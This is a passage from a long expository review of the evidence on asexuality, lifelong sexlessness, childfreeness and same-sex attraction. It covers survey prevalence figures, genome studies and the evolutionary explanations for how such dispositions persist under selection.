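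A rough calculation shows that genetic change is unlikely to have caused the American rise. Suppose that reluctance to have children varies between people much as height does, and that everyone above a certain level is childfree. If 14 per cent are above that level, it lies 1.08 standard deviations above the average. For 29 per cent to be above it, the average would have to rise by 0.53 standard deviations. If the heritability of this reluctance is 0.4, the formula that breeders use to predict the effect of selection implies that the parents would have to be 0.53 / 0.4 = 1.3 standard deviations more reluctant than average. That is above the childfree level, so the typical parent would have to be someone who did not want children. But people who do not want children presumably have fewer of them, so selection should make any genes behind their reluctance rarer.

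The cause must therefore be mostly people's circumstances or what they are willing to tell a survey. Events may change attitudes quickly. Neal and Neal cite evidence that more people identified as childfree after a 2022 US Supreme Court ruling allowed states to restrict abortion.

Genes could still influence who responds to new circumstances. If these make everyone half a standard deviation more reluctant to have children, the people who become childfree are those who were already fairly close to not wanting any, and genes may partly explain why some of them were. A mildly reluctant woman today may have no children, while her great-grandmother, equally reluctant but without reliable contraception, had four. Kohler and his colleagues made a similar argument about the Danish twins. The Neals' surveys cannot test this because they contain no genetic data. Researchers could test it by asking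 the three questions of identical and fraternal twins born in different decades.

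## How many people feel no sexual attraction, and what is known about the causes?

Most people who do not want children presumably still want sex, but a much smaller group have never felt sexually attracted to anyone. Natural selection seems to explain this group less easily than people who simply do not want children, because sexual desire was the main thing that led people to have children before reliable contraception. Estimates of the group's size depend heavily on whether researchers ask about attraction, desire or behaviour.

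### Attraction, desire and behaviour

A woman who has never been attracted to anyone, but has sex with her husband because she enjoys the closeness, is asexual. A monk who is attracted to women but keeps a vow of chastity is celibate. A man who used to be attracted to women but has lost interest in sex since falling ill has low desire. A 50-year-old man who has never had sex because he always wanted a partner but never found one is sexless.

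SAIGE's *Asexuality Fact Sheet* (2026), written for counsellors, lists intimacy, reproduction and pleasure among the reasons why some asexual people have sex. Bogaert's *Asexuality* (2004), the study that first drew wide attention to the subject, distinguishes asexuality from clinical low desire because people with low desire usually are, or once were, attracted to somebody. This distinction does not settle whether a lifelong lack of attraction could itself be a disorder. Asexual people may also fall in love. *What Do Asexual Women Want?* cites two studies in which only 26 and 37 per cent of asexual people identified as aromantic, meaning that they feel no romantic attraction.

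Whether people have sex is a poor guide to whether they feel sexual attraction. In a Danish survey of 2017–2018, 23.0 per cent of men and 28.8 per cent of women who had ever had sex were sexually inactive (Andresen, Graugaard and colleagues, *Sexual Inactivity and Dysfunction in Denmark*). If the estimates below are roughly right, hardly any of them can have been asexual.

The labels people use can also be misleading. According to *Asexuality vs. sexual interest/arousal disorder*, only about two-thirds of people in the asexual community identify specifically as asexual. Others call themselves "gray-asexual" because they feel attraction occasionally, or "demisexual" because they feel it only after forming an emotional bond. A survey that asks whether people have *never* felt attraction would probably exclude both groups.

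### Two British estimates

Bogaert took his data from a British survey of sexual behaviour carried out after the AIDS epidemic began. Interviewers questioned 18,876 people aged 16 to 59 from a random sample of households. One question asked whom they had felt sexually attracted to, and one of its six possible answers was "I have never felt sexually attracted to anyone at all." In total, 195 people chose this answer, 57 men and 138 women. They made up 1.05 per cent of the sample, or about 0.7 per cent of men and 1.3 per cent of women, excluding people who refused the question or had severe trouble with language or reading. Almost the same share, 1.11 per cent, were gay, lesbian or bisexual based on the same question.

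The asexual people began sexual activity later than others, if at all, and had fewer partners. Still, 33 per cent were married or living with a partner, and another 11 per cent had been in the past.

Aicken, Mercer and Cassell (2013), in *Who reports absence of sexual attraction in Britain?*, compared this survey, which dates from 1990–1991, with another from 2000–2001. The share of people aged 16 to 44 who had never felt sexual attraction was 0.9 per cent in the earlier survey and 0.4 per cent in the later one. The later survey included 79 such people, of whom 28 had had sex, 19 had children and 17 were married. Most thought they had sex about as often as was right for them.

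Bogaert's 1.05 per cent and the figure of 0.9 per cent come from the same interviews, so the age limit explains most of the gap between them. The fall to 0.4 per cent is too large to be chance, but a real halving within ten years seems unlikely. People aged 26 to 44 in 2000 had been 16 to 34 in 1990, so the two surveys largely sampled the same generations. Some people will have first felt attraction during those years. If many had, the asexual people in 1990 should have been younger on average than everyone else, but Bogaert found that they were two years older.

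Differences in who took part and what they would tell an interviewer could easily matter more. Nearly 30 per cent of eligible people did not take part in the first survey. Bogaert suspects that asexual people were more likely to decline, since volunteers for sex research tend to have more sexual experience than those who refuse. He also thinks that face-to-face interviews made some people hide a lack of attraction. Aicken and colleagues think the effect of embarrassment is hard to predict. Statistical adjustments also matter when a group is this small. The 79 people were 0.65 per cent of the 12,110 interviewed, so the published 0.4 per cent presumably reflects weighting to match the population.

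### Later surveys

The largest recent survey is a Dutch national questionnaire that 182,000 people answered in 2023, reported in Statistics Netherlands' *The Netherlands has 2.7 million LGBTQIA people*. Asexual men made up 0.7 per cent of everyone aged 15 or over, and asexual women 1.2 per cent. Since each sex is about half the population, that means roughly 1.4 per cent of men and 2.4 per cent of women. Statistics Netherlands' *LGBTQIA* explains that the definition covers people who feel "little or no" attraction, which makes it wider than Bogaert's.

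In Northern Ireland, the research centre ARK (2025) asked 16-year-olds a question very close to Bogaert's. Five per cent said they had never felt attracted to anyone (3 per cent of boys and 6 per cent of girls). The figure was 4 per cent when ARK asked in 2014. Asexuality became much better known between the two surveys, so publicity does not seem to have changed the answers much.

| Survey | Ages | Definition | Share |
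|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1990–91 | 16–59 | Never attracted to anyone | 1.05% |
| Britain, 1990–91 | 16–44 | Never attracted to anyone | 0.9% |
| Britain, 2000–01 | 16–44 | Never attracted to anyone | 0.4% |
| United States, 2008–09 | Young adults | Not attracted to males or females | 0.45% |
| Netherlands, 2023 | 15 and over | Little or no attraction | 1.9% |
| Northern Ireland, 2014 | 16 | Never attracted to anyone | 4% |
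| Northern Ireland, 2025 | 16 | Never attracted to anyone | 5% |

Asking about a shorter period also gives a higher figure. In a Finnish study, 3.3 per cent of women and 1.5 per cent of men had felt no attraction *within the past year*. That would include people who had felt it earlier, such as a widow who has noticed nobody since her husband died. The figure in the Williams Institute's *1.7% of sexual minority adults identify as asexual* does not belong in the table because it is a share of American sexual minority adults, not of all adults.

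### Does the lack of attraction last?

The high figures for teenagers mostly reflect their age. In *Prevalence of Sexual and Gender Minorities in a Swedish Adolescent Community Population*, Claesdotter-Knutsson, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2025) followed teenagers in four Swedish municipalities. The share attracted to nobody fell from 10.2 per cent at age 14 to 2.1 per cent at 17 among girls, and from 9.4 to 3.4 per cent among boys, mainly because many had become attracted to the other sex. Only half of the original group answered at 17, but those who dropped out did not differ in sexual orientation from those who stayed.

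Researchers tend to treat a lack of attraction as something young people will outgrow. *Stability and Change in Gender Identity and Sexual Orientation*, a study of 912 youths, counted losing interest in girls or boys as a change, but not becoming interested after having been interested in neither. That is reasonable for nine-year-olds, some of whom told the interviewers they were too young for such feelings. It also means that nobody can tell which 14-year-olds who feel no attraction will still feel none at 40.

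The evidence on whether a lack of attraction lasts in adults is indirect. The asexual people in Bogaert's sample were older on average than the others, which suggests that most of them were not just late to feel attraction, but each person was questioned only once. Researchers would need to question the same adults repeatedly over many years to find out whether a woman who has never felt attraction by thirty is likely to feel it later.

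### Bodies and circumstances

Bogaert compared asexual people with others to look for clues to a cause. The asexual women had their first period at 13.5 years on average, compared with 12.9 for other women. Asexual people were also shorter, at 1.65 metres compared with 1.69, and in poorer health. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps to control both growth and puberty, and some researchers think it affects sexual orientation too. Bogaert therefore suggested that something in early development, perhaps exposure to hormones before birth, might alter both growth and attraction.

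These differences fall well short of showing a biological cause. Part of the height difference reflects the fact that 71 per cent of the asexual people were women, compared with 57 per cent of the others. If men are about 13 centimetres taller than women, this accounts for nearly 2 of the 4 centimetres. When Bogaert analysed the sexes separately, height still predicted asexuality in women, but only marginally in men. The difference in health disappeared once he took education and social class into account. Bogaert did not measure hormones or brains, and a poor diet in childhood can delay puberty and stunt growth even when the hypothalamus is not the cause.

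The social differences were at least as clear. Asexual people had less education and lower social class, went to religious services more often, and were less likely to be white. Bogaert proposed that an unusual childhood, with less contact with other children, might interfere with the development of attraction. Asexual people may also attend services more often because they feel comfortable in religious communities that value chastity. To check whether people with little education had misunderstood the question, Bogaert added back those with severe language problems and controlled for those problems. The results held, but this check would have missed milder misunderstandings.

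More women than men were asexual in Bogaert's sample and in the Dutch survey. Aicken and colleagues found no significant difference in 2000–2001, and among the Swedish 17-year-olds the share was higher in boys. Bogaert suggests that women may be less likely to recognise physical arousal as sexual, or that the question suits men better because it is worded as if desire were always aimed at somebody.

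*Sexual, Romantic, and Community Experiences of Individuals*, a study of autism and asexuality, had a larger sample of 10,419 participants, recruited largely through asexual websites and social media. People who join such communities may differ from other asexual people in education, age or autism, so we cannot use this sample to estimate education levels, ages or autism rates among asexual people in general.

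### A genetic study of people who have never had sex

The best genetic evidence related to this subject concerns people who have never had sex. *Life without sex* (Abdellaoui, Wesseldijk and colleagues, 2025) used the UK Biobank, which holds DNA and questionnaire answers from about half a million British volunteers, aged 39 to 73 when they joined. Of 405,117 participants of European descent, 3,929, or about 1 per cent of each sex, said they had never had vaginal, oral or anal intercourse.

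Abdellaoui and colleagues were looking for a measure of fitness that contraception does not distort. Someone without children today may have used the pill, but someone who never had sex would have left no children in any earlier society either. (Such a person could still have passed on genes by helping relatives, as Hamilton's rule allows.)

Sexlessness was associated with 148 of the 251 traits studied, most of them weakly. On average, sexless people were better educated, drank and smoked less, had fewer visits with friends and family, started wearing glasses earlier, and felt lonelier and less happy. A weak grip was associated with sexlessness only in men.

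They then tested 10.6 million points in the genome. Together, common variants accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in sexlessness among men and 14 per cent among women. The variants associated with sexlessness in men and women overlapped only partly, with a genetic correlation of 0.56. A genetic correlation measures how similar the genetic associations with two traits are, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (matching).

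The genetic correlation between sexlessness and childlessness among people who had had sex was 0.68 in women and 0.65 in men. For example, a genetic variant that makes people shy could slightly lower their chance of ever having sex and, if they do, their chance of settling down with someone. New mutations may keep replacing such variants as selection removes them, one of several ways the variation could persist.

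Although sexless people were lonelier, the genetic variants associated with sexlessness were also associated with less loneliness, depression and anxiety. Shared genes therefore probably don't explain sexless people's unhappiness, which may come from having no partner or may make it harder to find one. The same variants were associated with higher intelligence and more education, with genetic correlations of about 0.5. Abdellaoui and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory that human intelligence evolved because it attracted mates. But they also suggest that able young people may avoid relationships that could disrupt their careers. If that is the reason, the correlation is modern and is little evidence of how intelligence evolved.

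Abdellaoui and colleagues compared siblings to check whether these associations merely reflected differences in how families live. Only 7.4 per cent of their polygenic score's association with sexlessness came from differences between families, compared with 49 per cent for education in earlier research. However, the sibling sample included just 478 sexless people, and the association within families was not statistically significant by itself (p = 0.14), so the true share could be much larger.

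### Selection or migration?

Only one region of the genome, on chromosome 1, was individually significantly associated with sexlessness. Abdellaoui and colleagues looked up one variant there in the DNA of 3,458 people who had lived in Europe during the past 12,000 years. The frequency of the version associated with sexlessness today fell steadily from 87 per cent in the oldest group to 56 per cent in the last 2,000 years. Selection against sexlessness would produce this decline, but the researchers urge caution because nobody knows what the variant does or whether it had the same effect in the past.

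Migration could have produced the same change without any selection. Farmers from Anatolia began moving into Europe more than 8,000 years ago, and herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea followed about 5,000 years ago. Europeans today get most of their ancestry from these newcomers. Abdellaoui and colleagues pooled samples from the whole continent, calculated the frequency in each 2,000-year period, and describe no correction for ancestry. If the earlier hunter-gatherers had a frequency of 87 per cent and contributed a quarter of later Europeans' ancestry, and the newcomers had a frequency of 46 per cent, the mixture would have a frequency of 0.25 × 87 + 0.75 × 46, or about 56 per cent, which is the observed figure.

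Selection through sexlessness alone, by contrast, would have had to be surprisingly strong. The odds of carrying this variant rather than the alternative fell from 87:13 to 56:44, a factor of about 5.3. If that took 360 generations, each copy must have cut a person's expected number of children by about 0.5 per cent. To do this only by preventing sex, each copy would have to raise the chance of lifelong sexlessness by half a percentage point, but the average chance today is 1 per cent and the variant's measured effect is small. The variant may have reduced the number of children in other ways, or sexlessness may once have been more common.

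On this evidence, migration is at least as good an explanation as selection. Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing each ancient person's DNA with that expected from their ancestry, preferably for many of the variants associated with sexlessness and not just one.

### Too few partners or too little desire?

Abdellaoui and colleagues think their results reflect difficulty in finding partners more than a lack of desire. Sexlessness was more common among men in areas with fewer women, and among both men and women in areas with more unequal incomes. Asexuality would not obviously produce either pattern. The traits associated with sexlessness, such as introversion, wearing glasses from an early age and physical weakness in men, also resemble the stereotype of the "nerd" who struggles to find a partner. Asexual people in Bogaert's sample had less education than others, whereas the genetic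 variants associated with sexlessness are also associated with more education.

The regional evidence is weak. For men, the correlation with the local share of women was −0.07, which accounts for about half a per cent of the variation. The associations were significant for where people lived at the time of the study but not for where they were born, so single people may have ended up living in different places from couples.

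By a rough calculation, asexuality is probably a minority cause of sexlessness, but not a negligible one. If 0.4 per cent of people have never felt sexual attraction, and about two-thirds of those have never had sex, as in the British survey of 2000–2001, then about 0.26 per cent of the population are asexual and have never had sex. Bogaert's figures, 1.05 per cent asexual with fewer than half of those never having had sex, put this share at about 0.5 per cent at most. About 1 per cent of the Biobank participants had never had sex, so asexual people might make up between a quarter and a half of that group. These limits are only rough because the surveys covered different ages.

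Abdellaoui and colleagues also tested whether their polygenic score for sexlessness predicted asexuality in 8,719 Australians, and it did not. This is only weak evidence against a genetic overlap between the two, because the test could easily have missed one. If 1 per cent of the sample were asexual, that would be fewer than ninety people. The score also predicted sexlessness itself poorly. It predicted a later first experience of intercourse, but its association with never having had a sexual partner was significant only among women.

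The Biobank did not ask why people had never had sex, or whether they had ever felt attraction. An asexual woman who has sex with her husband would count as having had sex, while a man of fifty who never found a partner and a monk who kept his vow all his life would both count as never having had it. The 17 and 14 per cent therefore describe how much common genetic variants matter to never having had sex, whatever the reason. The heritability of asexuality could be higher or lower, and a study of it would need to ask about attraction in a sample with DNA data.

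Abdellaoui and colleagues cite the Neals' survey of childfree adults in Michigan as evidence that the drive to have sex is much more widespread than the drive to have children. Sexlessness is the wrong measure of sexual drive, because many people who don't have sex still have the drive. Surveys of sexual attraction are a better measure, and they also support the claim, since about 2 per cent or fewer of adults report little or no sexual attraction to anyone.

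## How can a disposition that lowers reproduction survive selection?

People who have few children pass on few of their genes, so a genetic variant that makes its carriers less likely to reproduce should become rarer over the generations. Yet some people feel no sexual attraction, some do not want children, and some are attracted only to their own sex. Researchers have studied this puzzle mostly in same-sex attraction, where the drop in fertility is easy to see. For *Fertility of Czech Gay and Straight Men, Women, and Their Relatives*, Fořt, Flegr and colleagues (2024) surveyed people aged thirty or over, mainly in Czechia. Gay men had 0.23 children on average, compared with 1.44 for straight men.

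Selection can act on a disposition only if genes contribute to it. Genes do play some part in same-sex attraction, so biologists need to explain why the genetic variants involved still exist. Selection may be too weak to have removed them, or mutation may keep producing new ones. The variants may also benefit other people who carry them, or they may have reduced reproduction only slightly until recently.

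### Weak selection and new mutations

Suppose that a variant raises a man's chance of being gay from 2 to 2.2 per cent and has no effect on women. Using the Czech averages of 1.44 children for straight men and 0.23 for gay men, each male carrier would have 0.002 × (1.44 − 0.23), or about 0.0024, fewer children on average. That is 0.17 per cent of the average for straight men, but selection against the variant would be half as strong because half of its copies are in women. Selection would take about 800 generations, or 20,000 years, to halve the ratio of this variant to the alternative, so the variant could survive that long without benefiting anybody.

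Over much longer periods selection would remove it, unless mutation replaced it. Copying errors create new harmful variants in every generation, and a variant's frequency settles where mutation adds copies as fast as selection removes them. Let μ be the chance that a normal copy of a gene mutates, c the proportion by which one harmful copy reduces its carrier's expected number of children, and q the frequency of harmful copies. Mutation then raises the frequency by about μ per generation, and selection lowers it by about qc. The two balance when

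q ≈ μ/c

With a mutation rate (μ) of 1 in 100,000 and a 1 per cent reduction in reproduction (c), q is 0.00001/0.01 = 0.001, so one copy of the gene in a thousand is the harmful variant. This formula applies to partly dominant variants, which affect people who have a single copy. A fully recessive variant that reduced reproduction by 1 per cent in people with two copies would settle at a higher frequency, near the square root of μ/c, or about 0.03, because nearly all its copies would be in people it does not affect.

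A variant with a frequency of 0.001 matters little by itself, but a trait may depend on thousands of genes. If 5,000 sites each had such a harmful variant, a person would carry 2 × 5,000 × 0.001 = 10 of them on average, since people have two copies of almost every gene. By chance, most people would carry between 4 and 16. People would therefore still differ in the trait even though selection was continually removing variants.

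Barron and Hare (2020), in *Prosociality and a Sociosexual Hypothesis for the Evolution of Same-Sex Attraction*, say that same-sex attraction is too common for recurrent mutation to maintain it. That is right if they mean a single gene, because at a frequency of 0.001 only about one person in 500 would carry the variant. The argument is less convincing if many genes influence the trait, because the trait can then be far more common than any of the variants behind it. However, mutation cannot easily explain variants that are common themselves. At the same mutation rate, a variant could stay at a frequency of 30 per cent only if it reduced reproduction by no more than about 0.003 per cent.

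### Variants that benefit other carriers

A variant that lowers reproduction in one way can become common if it raises it in another. Pleiotropy means that one gene affects several traits, and biologists call it antagonistic when some of the effects raise fitness and others lower it. The variant in the example above would not become rarer if the other male carriers had about 0.0025 more children each, or one extra child per 400 men. A slight increase in confidence or sociability might be enough. No survey could detect such a small benefit from one variant, so researchers have to add up the effects of many.

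In sexually antagonistic selection, a variant lowers fitness in one sex and raises it in the other. For the variant to spread, the gain must usually be about as large as the loss, but the X chromosome is an exception. Women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so two-thirds of all copies are in women. A rare variant on the X chromosome that reduces the number of children men have by 2 per cent will spread if it increases the number by more than 1 per cent in women who carry one copy.

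Heterozygote advantage means that people with one copy of a variant have more surviving offspring, on average, than people with two copies or none. The standard example is the sickle-cell variant, which protects people with one copy against severe malaria but gives people with two copies a dangerous blood disease. If having no copy reduces fitness by 10 per cent relative to having one, because of malaria, and having two reduces it by 90 per cent, the variant's frequency settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10 per cent. About 18 per cent of people then have one copy and benefit, while 1 per cent have two and are ill. Selection maintains the variant because it benefits people with one copy, so some children continue to inherit two.

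A variant may also have an advantage only while it is rare. If a population had few males, each male would father many offspring on average, and genes for producing sons would spread until males were no longer scarce. *Biological, genetic, neurological and environmental influences on homosexuality*, a review, treats this effect, called frequency dependence, as vital to explaining how variants linked to homosexuality persist. The idea is coherent, but to support it researchers would have to show that the variants do better where fewer people carry them, not just that carriers benefit in a single population.

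### What genome studies of same-sex behaviour have found

Much of the genetic evidence comes from a 2019 study by Andrea Ganna and colleagues. They analysed the DNA of 477,522 people in Britain and the United States, about 4 per cent of whom had had at least one same-sex partner. According to *Probing the genomic landscape of human sexuality*, a review of such research, they found five places in the genome associated with ever having had such a partner, none of them on a sex chromosome. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for 8 to 25 per cent of the variation in this behaviour. These differences can't be used to predict an individual's behaviour.

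Asking whether someone has *ever* had a same-sex partner does not measure attraction. It would include a woman who had one same-sex encounter at university and exclude a man who had always been attracted to men but never acted on it. Diamond, in *Mining the Gaps*, notes that Ganna and colleagues warned against treating this measure as a proxy for sexual orientation, since behaviour depends on opportunity as well as motive. They used it because it was the only measure available in all their data.

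Zietsch, Sidari and colleagues (2021) used these results to look for antagonistic pleiotropy. They ran a second genome study of 358,426 people to find variants associated with the number of opposite-sex partners. Among people who had only had opposite-sex partners, the variants associated with same-sex behaviour were also associated with having more partners. According to the University of Queensland's summary, *Why has same-sex sexual behaviour persisted during evolution?*, the result held in an independent sample. It also mostly held, with less statistical confidence, when the researchers counted only people whose partners were predominantly of their own sex. Physical attractiveness, risk-taking and openness to experience each explained part of the association, but most of it remained unexplained.

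In the researchers' computer simulations, a mating advantage of this kind could maintain same-sex behaviour even though the behaviour reduced reproduction. Without any compensating benefit, the behaviour would probably have disappeared. The simulations show that the explanation could work, but not that the extra partners led to extra children. According to figures that Fořt and colleagues took from the study's supplementary material, the variants associated with male same-sex behaviour had a genetic correlation of 0.18 with number of children among straight men. Among straight women, the variants had a correlation of 0.01 with number of children and 0.32 with number of partners.

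Fořt and colleagues think these figures support both heterozygote advantage and sexually antagonistic selection. The support for sexually antagonistic selection seems doubtful if the supposed benefit is higher fertility in women, because a correlation of 0.01 is practically zero. The figures fit a benefit to straight men better, although contraception may have hidden a benefit that women once had.

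Song and Zhang (2024) found genetic differences between people who had had partners of both sexes and people who had had only same-sex partners. The variants associated with bisexual behaviour in men were associated with having more children, while those associated with exclusive same-sex behaviour were associated with having fewer. The association with having more children disappeared once Song and Zhang accounted for variants associated with risk-taking in men. They concluded that the risk-taking variants lead both to bisexual behaviour and to more children, which may be why bisexual behaviour has persisted.

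Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed this work in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*. They argue that Song and Zhang present only one of the possible explanations, and that the data cannot distinguish between them. For instance, a man who has had many partners of both sexes may describe himself as a risk-taker for that reason. The association would then arise partly because sexual history affects how people describe their risk-taking.

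Benning and colleagues also warn that all such studies can mistake a variant for a cause when it is merely more common in a group with a different environment. For example, African Americans are exposed to more air pollution on average, so an American study of asthma that didn't adjust for ancestry could wrongly conclude that variants more common among them cause the disease. Geneticists do make this adjustment, but in 2019 several research teams found that even the largest studies of height had not done so fully. The error for each variant was small, but the errors were in the same direction across many variants, so they accumulated when researchers added up the effects. Research on whether variants for same-sex behaviour have hidden benefits also depends on adding up many tiny effects.

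These samples also do not represent humanity, because they consist mostly of people of European descent in two rich countries. *Probing the genomic landscape of human sexuality* notes that fewer than 6 per cent of the people approached for the British sample and 2 per cent for the American one took part. *Discovery of new genetic loci for male sexual orientation in Han population*, a Chinese study and one of the few done elsewhere, compared 521 gay men with 1,270 straight men and found no variant that reached the usual standard of significance in its main analysis. A study this small could have missed effects as small as those in the Western studies, so its result is only weak evidence against their findings.

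### Do gay men's relatives have more children?

An older approach is to look for the benefit in families. In 2004 the psychologist Andrea Camperio Ciani and his colleagues compared 98 gay and 100 straight men from northern Italy, who reported on more than 4,600 relatives. The mothers and maternal aunts of the gay men had more children than those of the straight men, but the paternal aunts did not.

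This pattern suggested a variant on the X chromosome that makes men attracted to men and makes women more fertile. A man gets his X chromosome from his mother, who shares much of hers with her sisters. He doesn't get one from his father, so he doesn't share it with his father's sisters. In *Sexually Antagonistic Selection in Human Male Homosexuality*, Camperio Ciani, Cermelli and Zanzotto (2008) then compared mathematical models in which one or two genes affect both traits. Only a model with two genes, at least one of them on the X chromosome, reproduced all the patterns they had found.

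Fořt and colleagues tested the theory with a much larger sample of 459 gay and 7,312 straight men and registered their predictions before analysing the data. The table shows their averages alongside the Italian ones and those from a later study of 264 gay and 240 straight men by Camperio Ciani's group.

| Relatives | Study | Children, families of gay men | Children, families of straight men |
|---|---|---|---|
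| Mothers | Italy, 2004 | 2.69 | 2.32 |
| Maternal aunts | Italy, 2004 | 1.98 | 1.51 |
| Maternal aunts | Later European sample | 1.96 | 1.54 |
| Paternal aunts | Later European sample | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Mothers | Czechia, 2024 | 2.20 | 2.15 |
| Maternal grandmothers | Czechia, 2024 | 2.74 | 2.80 |
| Paternal grandmothers | Czechia, 2024 | 2.95 | 2.80 |

In the Czech data, only the figures for paternal grandmothers differed significantly. The difference was very small, and the theory does not predict it, because a gay man gets no X chromosome from his father's mother. Families in Czechia are generally small, which could have hidden the effect, so the researchers also looked at Christians, who have more children. The maternal grandmothers of gay Christians had fewer children than those of straight Christians (2.51 compared with 3.11), but this group included only 55 gay men.

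The Czech survey did not cover aunts, but a second Czech survey did and found no difference on the mother's side. Camperio Ciani (2026) reviews these and other results in *The motivational architecture of sexual orientation across development and evolutionary persistence*. He still considers his theory worth testing, and points out that his group has found the maternal pattern in several datasets. But he accepts that these studies are not independent replications, because they share investigators, methods and some families. He also accepts that the newer results contradict any simple rule that holds in every population.

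The X-linked theory is probably not a general explanation, given the larger samples and the null results for maternal aunts. If it fails, other kinds of pleiotropy remain possible, and one argument against heterozygote advantage becomes weaker. Earlier modellers had rejected heterozygote advantage partly because it does not predict a difference between the mother's side and the father's.

There is less evidence on women, and it is contradictory. Camperio Ciani describes a study by his own group in which the parents of 487 lesbian women had more children than the parents of straight women (2.43 compared with 2.22). The lesbian women's paternal aunts and maternal uncles also had more children, but their maternal aunts did not. He thinks this fits a balance between lower reproduction in some carriers and higher reproduction in their relatives on both sides of the family. Fořt and colleagues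 found the opposite for parents, with lesbian women's mothers averaging 2.09 children and straight women's 2.20, but they had only 79 lesbian women. Same-sex attraction may also have reduced reproduction less in women than in men. In the Czech sample, lesbian women had 1.21 children and straight women 1.55, a far smaller gap than between gay and straight men. Fořt and colleagues suggest that ancestral women attracted to women may have had no fewer children than other women.

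### Older brothers and development before birth

Comparisons of mothers can also mislead because gay men have more older brothers on average than straight men do, so a sample of gay men will tend to come from larger families even if their mothers are not unusually fertile. One remedy is to compare only first-born sons. In an Italian study, the mothers of first-born gay men had more children than those of first-born straight men (1.78 compared with 1.54), but in the Czech study they had slightly fewer (1.89 compared with 1.95).

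The link between having older brothers and being gay, called the fraternal birth order effect, has itself held up well. Camperio Ciani cites an analysis of 14 samples with 5,390 men, in which the odds of being gay were 38 per cent higher for men with one older brother than for men with none. If 2 per cent of men without older brothers are gay, that would mean about 2.7 per cent of men with one. In Dutch population registers covering nine million people, a man's odds of having entered a same-sex union rose by only about 8 per cent per older brother, but entering a union is a different measure from attraction.

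Fořt (2026) explains in *Fraternal Birth Order Effect and Other Sibship Effects* that only brothers born to the same mother seem to contribute to the effect, not step-brothers or half-brothers on the father's side. This makes upbringing an unlikely cause. The usual explanation is that some mothers develop antibodies to male proteins during pregnancies with boys, and that these antibodies affect brain development in later sons. One laboratory study supports this directly. It found more antibodies to a male-specific protein in the mothers of gay men.

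But *Birth Order and Family Size of UK Biobank Subjects*, a study of about 171,000 people, found that older brothers also raised the odds of homosexuality in women, and that older sisters raised them in men. It concludes that the antibody explanation needs to be expanded or abandoned, because male proteins alone would not obviously produce these effects.

A disposition can persist even if people do not differ genetically. If any mother's body may react to a male pregnancy, some younger sons in every generation will be affected, whatever genetic variants they carry. Selection could still change the reaction, but it might not if the reaction is part of an immune system that protects mothers in other ways. Chance events in brain development could also produce differences that nobody inherits, which may be one reason identical twins often differ in sexual orientation.

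### Helping nieces and nephews

By Hamilton's rule, someone who forgoes one child must add two nieces or nephews to make up for the genetic loss, because people share half of their genes with a child and, on average, a quarter with a niece or nephew. These nieces and nephews count only if they would not have been born or survived without that person's help, so affection alone does not offset the loss.

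Gay men in the Czech sample had 1.21 fewer children than straight men. To offset this, each would need to help his siblings have about 2.4 additional children, which is more than most people could plausibly manage in a country where mothers have about two children each.

The best evidence for unusual generosity comes from Samoa. The psychologist Paul Vasey and his colleagues have studied *fa'afafine*, people born male who usually live in a feminine role and are attracted to men. The fa'afafine said they were more willing than other men to look after their nieces and nephews and to spend money on them. Researchers who compared gay and straight men in the United States and Britain did not find this difference. One explanation is that Samoan families include fa'afafine and rely on them, while many gay men in Western countries have lived at a distance from their relatives.

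Willingness to help relatives does not show that the help leads to more children, and Barron and Hare find very little evidence that gay people anywhere increase their relatives' reproduction. Camperio Ciani cites a later Samoan study of 358 fa'afafine and 703 men attracted to women. The fa'afafine had more older brothers, but their families were not significantly larger once the researchers allowed for birth order. Barron and Hare add that kin selection would explain why someone had no children, but not why he was attracted to men. In other animals, kin selection has produced helpers that do not breed, such as worker bees, and they do not need same-sex attraction to fill that role.

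Religious celibacy offers a test case that doesn't depend on attraction. Many Tibetan Buddhist families in western China used to send a younger son to a monastery, where he stayed celibate for life. In 2022 Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and their colleagues published a study of 530 households in 21 villages there. Men with a monk for a brother owned more yaks and had more children than men whose brothers were not monks, and their wives started having children earlier. Parents with a son in the monastery also had more grandchildren, but sisters of monks gained little or nothing.

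The likely reason is inheritance. A monk could not own the family's land or herds, so his brothers had fewer rivals for them. Micheletti and colleagues also built a mathematical model, in which celibacy evolved much more easily when parents made the decision than when the boy did. Grandparents share a quarter of their genes with every grandchild, whichever son is the father. If a boy would have had three children, his parents lose nothing genetically as long as his brothers have three more. The boy needs six more nieces and nephews to make up for the loss, because he is half as closely related to them as to his own children. Sending him to a monastery is therefore in his parents' genetic interest but against his own when his brothers have between three and six extra children.

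Families did not send sons to the monastery at random, so something else may explain part of the result. For example, wealthy households may have found it easier to spare a boy. Still, the difference between brothers and sisters fits the idea that competition for property mattered. However, the study is about a custom that parents followed. The boys did not need a genetic disposition towards celibacy, and the monks presumably had ordinary sexual desires.

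Fořt and colleagues mention a similar idea about same-sex attraction, that older brothers or parents in farming societies benefited when a younger son did not compete for a share of the land. They think there is too little evidence to confirm or reject it.

### Was there always a cost?

The disposition may not have lowered reproduction in the past, although all these explanations assume it did. Men attracted to men may often have married and had children because their families expected it. The benefits of a genetic variant can also change. According to a University of Michigan news article, an earlier study by Song and Zhang of more than 300,000 people in the UK Biobank found that people with more sexual partners no longer had more children once the contraceptive pill became available in the 1960s. The variants associated with same-sex behaviour are now associated with having fewer children.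 If they once spread because carriers had more partners, that advantage may have ended within living memory.

Some biologists think that a degree of same-sex attraction was useful in itself. Barron and Hare argue that human evolution favoured people who got on well with others, and that sex between members of the same sex helped to form bonds and settle conflicts, as it seems to among bonobos. Many genetic variants would each have contributed a little. When these variants combine at random, a few people inherit so many that they are attracted only to their own sex. This fits the fact that mixed attractions are more common than exclusive same-sex ones. There is no direct evidence that same-sex behaviour helped our ancestors in this way, and Barron and Hare admit that such accounts are hard to prove or disprove.

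Comparisons between species provide an indirect test. Gómez, Gónzalez-Megías and Verdú (2023), in *The evolution of same-sex sexual behaviour in mammals*, found reports of such behaviour in 261 species, about 4 per cent of all mammals. It was more common in social species than in solitary ones. Among males, it was also more common in species where males sometimes kill other adults, which would make sense if the behaviour reduces conflict. Many species have been watched too little for anyone to know whether they show it, and Gómez and colleagues tried to correct for this.

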